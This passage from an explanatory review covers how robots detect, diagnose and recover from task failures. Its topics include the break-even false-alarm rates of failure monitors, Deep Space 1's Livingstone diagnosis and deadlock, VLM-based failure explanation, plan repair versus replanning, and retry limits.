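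Even when an attempt is beyond recovery, an alarm can save time by ending it early. RESCUE compares this saving with the losses from false alarms for a robot that responds to every alarm by stopping, resetting the scene and starting again. The researchers measure both in resets and assume that a typical successful run counts as a tenth of a reset.

The break-even false-alarm rate, f*, is the share of otherwise successful runs that the monitor can interrupt before it costs more than it saves:

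f* = (F / S) × d · k · (T − t) / (1 + k · (u − L) + C)

These are the inputs for a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for some time:

| Symbol | Meaning | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | Share of runs that fail | 13.72% | 11.43% |
| S | Share of runs that succeed | 86.28% | 88.57% |
| d | Share of failures that set off an alarm | 87.9% | 51.9% |
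| k | Cost of one step, in resets | 0.00103 | 0.00089 |
| T | Length of a failed run, in steps | 220 | 220 |
| t | Average step of a correct alarm | 133.0 | 129.3 |
| u | Average step of a false alarm | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| L | Average normal length of the runs interrupted by false alarms | 116.0 | 128.9 |
| C | Average cost of completing a task if the robot ignores alarms, in resets | 0.2972 | 0.2551 |
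| f* | Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| | Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, a correct alarm saves the last 87 steps of a failed run. Allowing for missed failures, the saving per failure is 0.879 × 0.00103 × 87, or about 0.079 resets. A false alarm adds one reset plus 0.297 for redoing the task, less 0.056 for the time saved by stopping the good run early, for a total of 1.241. Dividing 0.079 by 1.241 and multiplying by F / S (0.159) gives 1.01%.

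The monitor's actual rate was seven times higher. Acting on its alarms raised the number of resets per completed task by 0.0835, or about 28%, compared with ignoring them.

Even an ideal detector that identified every failure at the first step would save only the 220 steps, worth 0.227 resets, because a failed run needs a reset anyway. One false alarm would cancel the savings from about 5.5 failures. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds about 6.3 times for every failure, so the detector would break even at one false alarm in roughly 34 successful runs, or 2.9%. Depending on when the false alarms occur, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues put the limit at 2.8% to 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% for π0.5.

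The two main tests did not show that any of the monitors reduced costs. When the researchers chose alarm thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight configurations raised no alarms on new runs. Yet across all the tests, the monitors did better than the reference in 61 of 75 comparisons using standard measures of detection and timing.

Measures such as ROC-AUC can mislead when failed runs last longer than successful ones. Every failure in RESCUE lasted until the 220-step limit, so a score that only counted elapsed time separated failures from successes perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 100%, even though it contained no information about what the robot was doing.

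### Frequent failures, cheap resets and gentler responses

When failures are more frequent, there are more failing runs to cut short and fewer successful runs that a false alarm could interrupt. In the test with the noisiest movements, 58% of runs failed, and acting on an ideal detector's alarms would be worthwhile even if it raised false alarms in up to about 10% of successful runs. This limit rises slowly as failures become more common, because the new attempt after a false alarm is also likely to fail. With the step and reset values from the OpenVLA-OFT example, it would approach only about 18% even if almost every run failed.

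Cheaper resets also make a higher false-alarm rate acceptable. If a reset cost as much as two successful runs instead of ten, the break-even rate in the OpenVLA-OFT example would be about 11% for an ideal detector and about 4% for the simple monitor, whose actual rate is 7.25%. The monitor would break even only if a reset cost about four-fifths as much as a successful run. That may be realistic for a robot that sorts blocks, but resetting a salad-making task could require buying new ingredients, such as chicken.

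A gentler response reduces the harm from each false alarm. Using RESCUE's recovery script instead of a reset cut the added harm of acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but the main tests still showed no net benefit. Landeg and Tambe had better results with Backtrack, which moves the arm back along its recent path and lets the policy try again. On long simulated tasks, it raised the success rate from 61.0% to 68.4% for one policy and from 85.3% to 92.4% for another.

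The benefit was smaller where failures were rare. For π0.5, which already succeeded 94.7% of the time, Backtrack added 1.6 percentage points, or 0.7 on runs not used to choose its settings. These gains don't contradict RESCUE's cost results, because Landeg and Tambe measured success within a generous time limit and did not penalize extra time.

### When failure is dangerous

RESCUE's cost model counts time and resets but not injury or damage. It also assumes the penalty for a reset instead of measuring it on a working robot. The experiments ran only in simulation, with one simple recovery script, so they do not establish how often an alarm would help a real robot or a better recovery method.

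To include damage in the formula, suppose each failure that the robot does not stop causes damage worth D resets. The saving per failure increases by d · D, and C increases by D · F / S. In the OpenVLA-OFT example, the simple monitor would break even at its actual false-alarm rate if D were only about 0.6. If D were 10, it could interrupt about half of all good runs and still be worth using.

This calculation assumes that resetting is safe and that the alarm comes before the damage. The monitor's correct alarms came at step 133 on average, which would be too late to save a glass bowl dropped at step 80.

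## Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose a robot tries to put a cup in a box, and a monitor raises an alarm because the cup is still on the table. "The cup is not in the box" describes the outcome but not the cause. Several mistakes lead to this outcome, and each needs a different response:

- The gripper closed before it reached the cup. The robot should repeat the movement and close the gripper later.
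- The gripper came down beside the cup. Closing it later won't help, so the robot has to change its approach.
- The robot never opened the box. Even a perfect grasp will fail until it lifts the lid.

### Livingstone's model of a spacecraft

Engineers automated diagnosis long before language models could plan. In May 1999, NASA's Remote Agent software took control of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. Ground controllers gave the software goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, and it worked out the commands itself. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Gamble and colleagues) describes its three components, which were a planner, an Executive that carried out the plan, and Livingstone, which diagnosed faults.

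Livingstone contained a model of how each hardware component normally behaved and how it could fail. Whenever the Executive sent a command, Livingstone predicted what the sensors should read next. If the actual readings differed, it searched for combinations of working and failed components consistent with the readings and chose the most likely one.

For example, suppose the Executive sends a command to switch on the camera. One sensor reports the position of the power switch, and another measures the current. Suppose each part fails independently one time in 1,000. If both sensors read "off", a single fault, a stuck switch, would explain both readings. If the camera were actually on, both sensors would have to be wrong, which has a probability of only about one in a million, so Livingstone would diagnose a stuck switch. If the switch sensor reads "off" but the current sensor detects a current,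 a stuck switch would explain the readings only if the current sensor were also faulty. A single faulty switch sensor is then about a thousand times more likely.

If the two sensors share a cable, one loose connection could make both readings wrong, but Livingstone can identify that cause only if its model includes the cable.

Remote Agent had to make this kind of distinction in flight. A trade-press report by McHale compares it to an engine warning light, which can mean a fault in the engine or in the sensor, and states that the software told the two apart correctly. The flight scenario also included these faults:

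- The camera's power switch stuck in the "on" position. After repeated attempts to switch the camera off, the software was to treat the switch as permanently stuck and make a new plan that left the camera on.
- A device stopped communicating over the data bus. The remedy was to reset its connection.
- A thruster valve stuck closed. From an error in the spacecraft's orientation, Livingstone could infer that one of a particular pair of valves had failed, but not which one. It didn't need to know, because switching to another control mode would work in either case.

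The thruster example shows that a diagnosis only needs to be precise enough to choose a response. A robot may not need to know whether its gripper or the wet tomato caused a slip if drying both would solve the problem.

The team simulated these faults by feeding false sensor readings to the software, because real failures might not have occurred during the test. The flight is therefore good evidence that Livingstone's reasoning worked on board a real spacecraft, but not that its model covered the faults a spacecraft would actually develop.

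### The deadlock

The experiment produced one real failure, in software that Livingstone's hardware models did not cover. Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May and achieved 70% of its objectives. At 7 a.m. the next day, the ground team noticed a problem. According to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), the first sign was that the software had not told the ion engine to shut down.

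In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues trace the failure to a deadlock in the Remote Agent's Executive. The Executive had stopped issuing commands because two of its concurrent processes were each waiting for an event that only the other could provide. The rest of the spacecraft was healthy.

The deadlock depended on precise timing. A process that checks for changes and finds none goes to sleep until the next signal. If the signal arrives after the check but before the process falls asleep, the process misses it and may sleep forever. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not triggered the error. In 1997, Havelund and colleagues had found an error of the same form in another part of the Executive with a model checker, a program that explores every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software.

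People diagnosed the deadlock by late that afternoon. They prepared a six-hour scenario that achieved the remaining 30% of the objectives that Friday. They also wrote a fix, but mission managers chose not to install it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was unlikely to recur.

### Explaining a failure from a recording

Livingstone's method suits a spacecraft because engineers know every part. Nobody has a complete model of a kitchen, so researchers have turned to language models, which can draw on general knowledge. Liu, Bahety and Song published an early system, REFLECT, in 2023. It summarised data from several kinds of sensor on a robot and had a language model explain the failure and suggest a correction.

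A long video contains too much irrelevant detail for a VLM to find the important moment reliably. *KITE* (Hosseinzadeh, Wong and Dayoub, 2026) therefore selects up to eight frames, mainly from moments with a lot of movement. For each frame, it labels the objects, estimates which are nearer, and draws a simple overhead map of the scene. It also records whether the gripper seems to have gained or lost contact with an object.

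KITE was tested on RoboFAC, a set of questions about videos of robot failures. In simulation, it raised the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at identifying the type of failure from 26% to 44%. On real robots, accuracy rose only from 38% to 43%. The same model was 84% accurate at telling whether a real robot had failed, so recognising failure was much easier than identifying its type. Further training on the benchmark's examples raised the model's accuracy at identifying the type of real failures to 58%.

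KITE's selection of frames also favours causes that create a lot of movement, such as a lettuce sliding out of the refrigerator, over those that create little, such as a gripper stopping a centimetre short. The maps omit height and the descriptions omit relations such as "inside", which makes it harder to tell whether a cup is in a box or behind it.

A written explanation can score well even when it contains a serious mistake. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues use two measures of similarity to a reference answer. One is ROUGE-L, which is higher when more of the same words appear in the same order. "The gripper closed too early" and "the gripper closed too late" share four of their five words, so the wrong answer gets a ROUGE-L score of 80%, even though the two diagnoses require opposite corrections.

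Past failures can help a model recognise new ones. *Fail-RAG* (Salvi and Hu, 2026) stores images of known failures in warehouse work with a description of each. While a robot works, the software retrieves the most similar examples and gives them to a VLM along with the new images. This raised accuracy by an average of about 25 percentage points across five kinds of operation, such as unloading pallets and assembling parts.

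The method worked better when the stored failures looked clearly different from one another, which is a problem for diagnosis because failures with different causes can look alike. The test images showed the same failure scenarios as the stored images, and there were only three for each combination of scenario and frame rate. Accuracy measured whether the VLM correctly labelled components, such as the arm or the pallet, as normal or anomalous. It did not measure whether the reason the VLM gave was right.

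### Embodied-Corrector: one changed factor at a time

To train a model to identify causes, researchers need failures whose causes they know. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Recover, Don't Just Continue*, create them from successful simulated runs. Their software copies the state of the simulator just before a step, changes one factor, and runs the step again. The recording up to that point is identical, so the change must have led to the failure. They vary seven factors, which might look like this in a kitchen:

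| Changed factor | Example | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation | The robot stops facing away from the counter | Move to a better position |
| Reachability | A chair blocks the planned stopping place | Find another place within reach |
| Grasp pose | The gripper closes above the tomato | Lower the gripper and grasp again |
| Timing | The gripper opens before the tomato is over the bowl | Pick up the tomato and release it later |
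| Container | The refrigerator door is only half open | Open it fully |
| Prerequisite | The robot starts cutting without the knife | Pick up the knife, then cut |
| Target | The robot takes the wrong one of two bowls | Put it back and take the right one |

The researchers used 350 simulated tasks and kept about 148,000 runs. Their model, Embodied-Corrector, receives the goal, the commands, and images from before and after the step. It then fills in four fields:

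- **Judge:** whether the step worked. For example, "no".
- **Cause:** what went wrong, such as "the gripper closed above the tomato and did not grasp it".
- **Sub:** what to do next, here "pick up the tomato" again.
- **Fine:** how to do it, such as "lower the gripper further, close it, check that the tomato moves with it, then lift".

The model first learns to fill in Judge and Cause, then learns to write the recovery plan from correct diagnoses. In use, however, it has to plan from its own diagnosis, which may be wrong. A further round of training addresses this by comparing two probabilities for each possible next word v of the plan:

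s(v) = q(v) − p(v)

Here p is the word's probability after the model's own diagnosis, and q is its probability after the correct one. Suppose the model diagnoses a gripper fault when the real problem is a closed refrigerator. If the word "open" has a probability of 10% after the wrong diagnosis and 70% after the right one, its score s is +0.6, and training makes "open" more likely. Training makes words with a negative score less likely, though the method weakens this penalty where the model's prediction of the next word is very uncertain.

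This training rewards a repair plan that fits the true cause even when the model has written down a false one, so the stated cause may not explain the plan. That matters if a person uses the stated cause to decide whether to trust the plan.

Pan and colleagues tested the four fields on new failures that they made in the same way. The first figure in each pair is for navigation and the second for handling objects:

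| Model | Judge | Cause | Sub | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RynnBrain-8B, before this training | 24% / 32% | 14% / 19% | 23% / 32% | 19% / 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% / 58% | 40% / 43% | 73% / 65% | 39% / 41% |
| Embodied-Corrector | 80% / 81% | 58% / 55% | 73% / 65% | 72% / 64% |

Embodied-Corrector is the trained version of RynnBrain-8B. Training greatly improved the model, but it still got the cause wrong more than 40% of the time, even on the kinds of failure it had trained on. Its detailed plans scored higher than its diagnoses, which suggests that it sometimes proposed the right repair despite naming the wrong cause.

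### Does knowing the cause help?

Pan and colleagues ran a control experiment to test whether a diagnosis helps more than a report that something failed. They gave three models simulated household tasks from the EB-ALFRED benchmark and changed only the feedback after a failure. Feedback that restated the bad outcome helped little, but stating the cause raised task success from 0.22 to 0.28 for RoboBrain2.5-4B, from 0.20 to 0.27 for MiMo-Embodied-7B and from 0.20 to 0.24 for InternVL3-8B.

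All three models improved by four to seven points, but Pan and colleagues do not report the number of trials, so it is hard to know how much of the gain is chance. A stated cause can also reveal the remedy, since "the refrigerator is closed" is almost an instruction to open it. Even when given the cause, the models failed more than 70% of the time, so lacking that information was only one of their problems.

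The researchers then connected Embodied-Corrector to executors that they kept fixed. In one test, GPT-5.5 wrote programs for a robot and revised them after each diagnosis. In the others, a VLA carried out the model's instructions:

| Fixed executor and test | Without Embodied-Corrector | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, diagnoses from untrained RynnBrain-8B | 55.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.5, correcting itself | 65.2% | 68.9% |
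| π0.5, familiar multi-step tasks in simulation | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| π0.5, new multi-step tasks in simulation | 1.2% | 7.3% |
| π0.5, real arm | 45% | 62% |
| LingBot-VLA, real arm | 51% | 70% |

Pan and colleagues emphasise Embodied-Corrector's gain of 13.9 points over the untrained model. It may be fairer to compare it with GPT-5.5 correcting itself. Against that baseline, Embodied-Corrector gained only 3.7 points, doing better in six of ten test conditions, equally well in two and worse in two.

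The gains on the real arm are larger and come from 100 attempts per method on five tabletop tasks. But Embodied-Corrector also checked each step, split the task into shorter instructions and allowed up to ten corrections. No version of the experiment made these changes without a diagnosis, so the results do not show how much the diagnosis itself contributed. Shorter instructions can also reduce success, as they did on simulated tasks that were already short. Pan and colleagues attribute that drop to rewording instructions that the VLA already handled well.

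### Failures with two causes

Failures outside the laboratory can have more than one cause. In two of Pan and colleagues' examples, a VLA failed without any deliberate change, and each failure combined two errors. When the robot tried to take an avocado from a sink, its gripper was too high and too far to one side. With an onion, the gripper was off to one side and closed too late. The training data also exclude failures that leave no visible sign or that the robot can't recover from, so a model could learn all seven factors without seeing an example such as a salad contaminated by a dirty cutting board.

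In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) studied combined causes with two simulated arms. One arm turns a key and holds it while the other pushes a door. The key springs back when released, so the door opens only if the arms act at the same time and the push is strong enough. The force required varies, and no sensor measures it.

The researchers introduced at most one fault per attempt, such as delaying one arm. In 386 attempts, both arms made the right movements but the door stayed shut. Only the timing was wrong in 133 of these, only the push was too weak in 134, and both problems occurred in 119. A single introduced fault can therefore combine with a stiff lock to produce a failure with two causes.

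Some of these failures are impossible to diagnose by observation alone. If the arm with the key is late, the other arm pushes with its usual force and stops before the key turns. The sensors record the same push whether or not it would have been strong enough, so the only way to find out is to push again while the key is turned.

Bonin and colleagues replayed the 386 failures with different responses, allowing two attempts at each:

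| Response | Repaired at first attempt | Repaired within two attempts | Attempts with a harder push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name one cause and apply one correction at a time | 206 | 211 | 261 |
| Correct timing or force, then both if that fails | 200 | 297 | 323 |
| Know the true cause | 289 | 297 | 312 |
| Correct both at once, without a diagnosis | 297 | 297 | 386 |

A diagnosis that allowed only one cause left many repairable failures unrepaired. Correcting every possible cause at once repaired as many failures as knowing the true cause, so diagnosis helped here only by avoiding some unnecessary hard pushes. That matters a great deal if pushing harder might break the key, but otherwise little. Similarly, a kitchen robot that responds to undercooked chicken by both raising the heat and frying for longer might burn the meal if only one change was needed.

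### When the explanation is wrong

A wrong explanation can be convincing because it fits all the evidence the robot has. In the door experiment, sensors on the pushing hand could not detect that the other hand was late. They recorded a normal push and a closed door, just as they would if the push were too weak. A robot relying on those sensors would push harder, even if the force was already sufficient.

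A detector using the positions of both arms distinguished late hands from weak pushes with scores of 97% to 100%, where 50% is chance. However, the delays followed a fixed schedule. When the arms started at random times, the scores fell close to chance, so a detector trained on one schedule may not work on another.

A VLM can also give the wrong answer when its internal activity contains the right one. Bonin and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL 8B, in three different wordings, whether the hand with the key was late. Its scores ranged from 47% to 98% depending on the wording, while a simple probe of the model's activations scored 99%. Showing the VLM a successful attempt on the same door beforehand raised its median score from 50% to 97%. For the pushing hand, the improvement was smaller, from 60% to 79%.

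Wrong diagnoses can also mislead a capable planner. In Pan and colleagues' programming test, GPT-5.5 scored about ten points lower with diagnoses from the untrained RynnBrain-8B than when it corrected itself. RynnBrain-8B usually named the wrong cause.

A failed repair suggests that the explanation behind it was wrong or incomplete. If pushing harder doesn't work, the robot at the door can still correct its timing. But a robot that attributes pink chicken to low heat, when the strips are too thick, may turn up the heat and discover its mistake only after the outside has burned.

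## Retrying, repairing the plan and planning again

A robot that has detected a failure, and perhaps found its cause, still has to choose a response. Suppose the salad robot has washed its last tomato and drops it on the way to the cutting board at step 16. These are its options at the level of the plan, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Response | When it can work | When it is futile |
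| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the step | The tomato slipped by chance and lies undamaged beside the board | The tomato is so wet that it will slip again |
| Repeat it differently | A lower or slower grip will hold the wet tomato | The tomato has rolled out of reach |
| Return to an earlier good state | The arm blocks the camera's view of the tomato, and moving it back to where the step began reveals it | The tomato is on the floor |
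| Insert a repair step | The tomato is on the floor, so the robot picks it up and washes it before resuming step 16 | The tomato has burst |
| Replace the rest of the plan | The tomato has burst on the clean board, so the robot crushes it into the dressing instead of slicing it | The tomato has burst on the floor |
| Change the goal | The person accepts a salad without tomato | The person asked for the salad because of the tomato |

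A robot can start partway down the list. If the camera shows the tomato on the floor, the first three responses would just waste time. The ordering by effort is also only approximate, because ten failed grasps can take longer than one trip to the sink.

### Behaviour trees

Programmers often write ordered alternatives as a behaviour tree, a structure that robotics took over from video games. A sequence node executes its branches in order and fails as soon as one of them fails. A fallback node tries its branches in order and succeeds as soon as one of them succeeds. A fallback node for getting the tomato onto the board could have four branches:

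1. Check whether the tomato is already on the board.
2. Sequence: check that the tomato is on the counter, grasp it, put it on the board.
3. Sequence: check that the tomato is on the floor, pick it up, wash it, put it on the board.
4. Ask a person for help.

If the tomato is on the floor, the first two branches fail their checks and the robot starts on the third. The software evaluates the tree repeatedly, so if a person puts the tomato on the board in the meantime, the first branch succeeds and the robot moves on to cutting.

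The robot can try only the alternatives that somebody has put in the tree. This tree has no branch for a burst tomato, so the robot would pick up the pulp and wash it. The tree also does not record earlier attempts. If the wet tomato slips every time the robot carries it back from the sink, the third branch will start again after each drop, and the robot will never ask for help.

### Repair or a fresh plan

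When none of the prepared alternatives fits, the robot needs new steps. It can repair the plan by changing only the steps that no longer work, or discard all the remaining steps and plan again from the current state.

*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) compares three programs that repair hierarchical plans, which divide a task into subtasks and each subtask into actions. For example, the task "make the salad" might contain the subtask "prepare the tomato", which contains the actions of washing, moving and slicing it.

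- **IPyHOPPER** returns to the smallest subtask that contains the failed action and looks for another way to do it. If there is none, it moves up to the next larger subtask. It then simulates the rest of the plan and repairs any later action that no longer works.
- **SHOPFIXER** records which action supplies each precondition. It can therefore trace how a disturbance affects later steps, but keeping these records takes extra computation.
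- **REWRITE** turns the problem into a new planning task whose solution must begin with exactly the actions the robot has already taken.

REWRITE's requirement rules out some sensible repairs. Suppose the robot has washed a tomato and moved it to the board but can't slice it, and the only other method in its library is to wash, move and crush a tomato. IPyHOPPER and SHOPFIXER can start that method from the beginning, so the robot washes and moves the tomato a second time. REWRITE rejects this plan because no method in the library repeats those steps. REWRITE was also often the slowest of the three. SHOPFIXER's records helped on larger problems, while IPyHOPPER could be faster on small ones because it is simpler.

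Repairing a plan is usually faster than making a new one. *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (2012) compared the two on a standard planning problem, requiring both methods to find the best possible plan. Repair was on average 10.6 times faster when it had to search further and 33.6 times faster when it did not. But *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) cites a proof by Nebel and Koehler that, in the worst case, reusing a plan is no more efficient than starting from scratch.

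Repair also tends to preserve more of the old plan, a property that planning researchers call stability. In one set of tests by Fox and colleagues, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0%. Stability matters if a person has approved the plan or is cooking alongside the robot, but it does not ensure that the robot keeps its commitments. Changing a single step could delay dinner by an hour, even when a completely different plan might have it ready on time. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) measured speed, stability and kept commitments separately and found that none was a good substitute for the others.

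### A threshold for replanning

Tewari combines these considerations in a formula. Let V be the value of completing the best plan still available, and let σ be the cost to other people or machines of each change to the plan. The values of the two options are:

repair = V − Δ − c_R − σD_R

replanning = V − c_P − σD_P

Here c_R and c_P measure the effort of computing the new steps, D_R and D_P are the numbers of changes, and Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best one. The robot should abandon the goal if neither option is worth as much as the alternative to continuing, such as calling a person.

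For example, suppose a repair takes one minute to compute, changes one step and leads to a worse salad, which the person minds as much as a four-minute delay. A fresh plan takes three minutes to compute and changes eight steps. If each changed step takes up σ minutes of other people's time, the total loss is 5 + σ minutes for the repair and 3 + 8σ minutes for the fresh plan. Replanning is better if nobody relies on the old plan (σ = 0), but repair is better once σ exceeds about 0.3.

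The damage depends on how the steps are connected. If one action breaks, the robot must recheck every action that depends on it, directly or through other steps. For a broken action chosen at random from a plan of n actions, the average number to recheck, including the broken one, is:

1 + R/n

R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other. In a 20-step plan where each step depends on the one before, R is 190 and the average is 10.5. If the 20 steps instead form four independent chains of five, R is 40 and the average is 3. A robot that prepares the chicken, lettuce and tomato independently therefore has less to repair when it drops the tomato.

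Language models make new plans easy to produce. According to Tewari, once replanning takes no effort, the only reason to keep an old plan is that others depend on it. But his basic model assumes that a new plan achieves its full value. A plan from a language model may contain new mistakes, so an old plan that has passed a check is worth keeping even when nobody else relies on it. Tewari tested his results numerically against the model's own assumptions, not on robots.

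Neither method prevents the robot from making the same mistake again. If the planner's description of the kitchen still lists the wet tomato as graspable, the best new plan may begin with the same grasp. The planner needs new information along with the request for a plan, for instance that the last grasp failed because the tomato was wet.

### Language-model planners

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) described an early system of this kind from Google's robotics group. Planners such as the group's earlier SayCan chose each step as if the previous one had worked. The new system added a text report to the language model's prompt after each step, for example on whether the step had succeeded and which objects were in view. The model then chose the next step, which could be a repeat or something new.

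Inner Monologue tested feedback to the model on a real arm that stacked blocks and sorted objects, with random errors added to its movements. The arm succeeded in 20% of runs when the model received only a list of objects at the start, 45% when the list was updated, 40% when the model was told whether each step had worked, and 90% with both kinds of feedback. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten runs per task, but the gain from combining the two is large. In 120 trials in an office kitchen, SayCan completed 30.8% of tasks and Inner Monologue completed 60.4% with both kinds of feedback. However, a person supplied the list of objects in the kitchen, so the result does not show how well the robot would have done using its own perception.

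Inner Monologue could also change the goal. When the model was instructed to put any two blocks in a bowl and then received the hint that "the purple block is too heavy", it proposed finding a lighter one. That hint is much more informative than a report that the grasp had failed.

Other designs supply such information automatically. *Recover* (Cornelio and Diab, 2024) combines a language model with an ontology, a formal description of the objects in a kitchen, their properties and the ways actions can fail. Under one of its rules, the robot has dropped an object if the gripper held it before an action that should not have released it and is empty afterwards. The ontology also stores advice for each type of failure, such as fetching another mug if a cup breaks, or picking the cup up if it is plastic. GPT-4 receives this advice along with the goal, the original plan and the current state,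 and writes a new plan.

The researchers tested 90 combinations of task and failure in a simulated kitchen. The tasks included making a simple salad in 26 steps and a more complex one in 33. The rules detected every failure, but the simulator gave them exact object and sound labels. The robot recovered from about 70% of the failures but completed only 59% of tasks with up to 20 steps and 33% of longer ones. Each test contained at most one deliberate failure, so many of the unfinished tasks probably failed because of mistakes in the new plan. GPT-4 often wrote plans for a robot with two arms, even when the prompt specified one arm.

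On the shorter tasks, a language model without the ontology replanned correctly in 18% of the cases that Recover had solved and 11% of those it had not. Choosing cases by Recover's results could bias the comparison in Recover's favour, but the model's success rate was low in both groups.

STAR, the system by Sakib and Sun that translates recipes one action at a time, keeps a library of repairs called FailNet. After a failure, STAR first checks whether repeating the action would be enough. If not, it searches FailNet for a repair, such as adding flour to a pancake mixture that contains too much water. If it finds none, a language model writes one, and STAR adds it to the library if it works.

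Storing repairs should save time when the same failure happens again, but the published test did not measure this. Sakib and Sun used 101 videos of robot failures and compared each proposed repair with a reference answer. The library alone was right 28% of the time, GPT-4 alone 74% and STAR 78%, with the last two differing by only about four videos. The test scored written plans, which can be impossible to carry out. One plan required the robot to collect scattered rice from a table, which it couldn't do.

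Some failures happen because the robot lacks information a person could easily supply. Shirasaka, Matsushima and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Recovery Prompting*, built a household robot that asks its operator for help or revises the prompts for its own models, then tries again. For example, if it can't find the tomatoes, asking where they are is more useful than searching the same shelf again.

### Training a model to replan

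A language model with fixed weights can use feedback only as well as its earlier training allows. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Replan for Error Recovery*, instead trained a small VLM with 2 billion parameters, ERR-VLM, on the results of its own attempts. In a simulator, the model could pick something up, put it down, move the arm to its home position or declare the task finished. The researchers started many attempts from one of three kinds of error:

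- An object was in the wrong place.
- The arm blocked the camera's view.
- An object or container that the task required was missing.

After each pick or place, a program scored the scene as progress minus penalties for mistakes. The model's reward included the change in this score, so it rose when the model moved a misplaced tomato into the right bowl and fell when it grasped something irrelevant. Without the penalties, the share of all test tasks that the model completed without a mistake fell from 20.9% to 2.8%.

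The test set contained 1,503 starting states from new tasks, a third of them with an error. For those with an error, the researchers measured how often each model corrected it and how often it then also finished the task without a mistake:

| Model | Corrected the error | Also finished without a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERR-VLM, trained only on examples | 42.5% | 8.6% |
| ERR-VLM, also trained by trial and error | 65.5% | 22.2% |
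| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.1% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 57.7% | 26.6% |

Training by trial and error helped considerably, but about 70% of the improvement in correcting errors came from moving the arm away more often when it blocked the view. The model did this in 89% of such cases, up from 41%. It corrected only 40% of misplaced objects, up from 27%. The behaviour carried over to a real arm, which the model moved out of the way 79% of the time, compared with never before this training.

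The second column, which shows how often each model finished the task properly after an error, matters more to the user. Even the best model did so in barely a quarter of the tasks. Like Recover's results, this suggests that correcting one failure is easier than completing the rest of the task.

### When the robot has lost a capability

A new plan can still fail if it needs a skill the robot has lost. For example, a robot with a broken wrist camera may be unable to grasp a tomato in the usual way. In *Enhancing Resilience in Robotic Systems through Self-Awareness and Adaptive Recovery*, Wu, Morozov and Kahl (2025) propose rebuilding the skill from the components that still work.

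They describe a skill as a chain of software components. A grasping chain might consist of a camera driver, an object detector, a motion planner and a gripper driver. The last component checks the result against several weighted criteria, adds up the weights of those the result meets, and compares the total with a threshold. If accuracy has a weight of 0.6, speed has 0.4 and the threshold is 0.8, a fast but inaccurate grasp scores 0.4 and the chain reports a failure.

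The system can then replace the faulty component with another that produces the same kind of output, such as a camera on the robot's head. It can also switch to a different chain that provides the same service. Wu and colleagues demonstrated the design on two industrial arms that picked up and placed objects. If the main motion planner failed to find a path, a behaviour tree called a second planner. They report no success rates, and they leave generating a new sequence of actions to work around a fault for future work. The approach also needs spare parts in the system, so rearranging the software won't help if the robot's only gripper breaks.

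A damaged robot can also search for a new way to use the body it has left. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, tested this on a six-legged walking robot:

1. Before deployment, a computer simulated millions of gaits and described each by the share of time each leg spent on the ground. With five levels for each of six legs, there are 15,625 possible combinations. The computer kept the fastest gait it found for each, which gave a map of about 13,000 gaits.
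2. After damage, the robot tries a promising gait from the map and measures its speed.
3. It updates the predicted speed of that gait and of similar ones. If a gait that relies on a missing leg is slow, the predictions for other gaits that use that leg also fall.
4. It repeats this until a gait reaches more than 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

The researchers tested the robot with one leg shortened, one unpowered, one missing, or two missing. With the standard gait, the damaged robot moved at 0.03 to 0.05 metres per second. After adapting, it typically reached 0.17 to 0.24, compared with 0.32 for the best gaits of the undamaged robot. Adaptation took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. The same method let a robot arm reach a target despite 14 kinds of joint damage, usually within 30 seconds.

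Cully and colleagues' robot didn't need to identify which leg was damaged, so a wrong diagnosis couldn't mislead it. But it did need a reliable measure of its performance and a way to make bad attempts safely. Eight clumsy walks across a laboratory do little harm, but trying to cut a tomato that clumsily might be dangerous. The planner also has to account for the change in the robot's abilities, because a robot that now walks at half speed may need to start cooking earlier.

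### Endless loops and dead ends

A robot can repeat a futile response indefinitely if its software doesn't count the attempts. In Butter-Bench, the robot kept receiving the instruction to redock although the charger didn't work. False reports of failure can also cause repetition. Huang and colleagues found that Inner Monologue made extra attempts when its success detector wrongly reported that a step had failed. In their simulated tests, a limit of 15 steps ended any such loop.

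A low limit on retries often makes sense because each failed retry is evidence that the cause will last. Suppose half of all failed grasps have a cause that retrying can't fix, and a retry works 80% of the time for the rest. The first retry then has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 13% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 3% chance. By then, the robot should have changed its grip or its plan.

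If the limit applies to each step and the count resets whenever a step succeeds, a robot can pick up the tomato, wash it and drop it forever, because the first two steps work every time. The software by Wu and colleagues avoids this with a single count for the whole sequence that never resets. After a failure, the robot returns to the last checkpoint, a point in the task that it reached successfully, or to an earlier one if that checkpoint is no longer usable. The task fails once the count reaches the limit or the checkpoints run out.

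Returning to a checkpoint restores only the software's place in the task. If a robot saves a checkpoint while holding a tomato and then drops the tomato, returning to the checkpoint won't put it back in the gripper. The robot has to pick it up again, and some changes can't be reversed.

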